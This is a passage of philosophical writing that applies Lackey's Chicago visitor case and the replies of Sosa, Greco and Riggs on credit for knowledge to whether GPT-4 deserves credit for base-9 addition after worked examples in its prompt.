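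Help in the prompt raises a problem that Jennifer Lackey posed for theories of this kind. In her example, Morris arrives in Chicago, asks a passer-by the way to the Sears Tower, and gets excellent directions. He now knows where the tower is, but his belief is true much more because of what the passer-by knew than because of anything Morris did. Lackey concludes that one can know something without deserving credit for it.

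Sosa replies that Morris deserves partial credit, and compares him to a quarterback whose touchdown pass manifests his own competence but manifests the team's more fully. Greco replies that Morris's efforts and abilities only need to be suitably involved. Wayne Riggs doubts that Morris knows, and also distinguishes two meanings of credit, attributability and praiseworthiness. A success can be attributable to someone without making her praiseworthy. Attributability is the relevant meaning for a language model, since we can ask whether a correct sum is due to the model's competence without asking whether to praise it.

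Lackey answers that a standard lenient enough to give Morris credit will also give it to people who are right by luck, like Mary with her sleeping husband. Similarly, a standard that gives GPT-4 credit for base-9 sums after sixteen worked examples might also give it credit for copying an answer from the prompt. One way to avoid this is to check what the model still had to do. If none of the examples contained the same sum, GPT-4 had to work out each column and carry correctly, even if it found some of the single-digit sums in the examples. If one did, GPT-4 only had to find the answer and repeat it, which would earn it no credit for addition.
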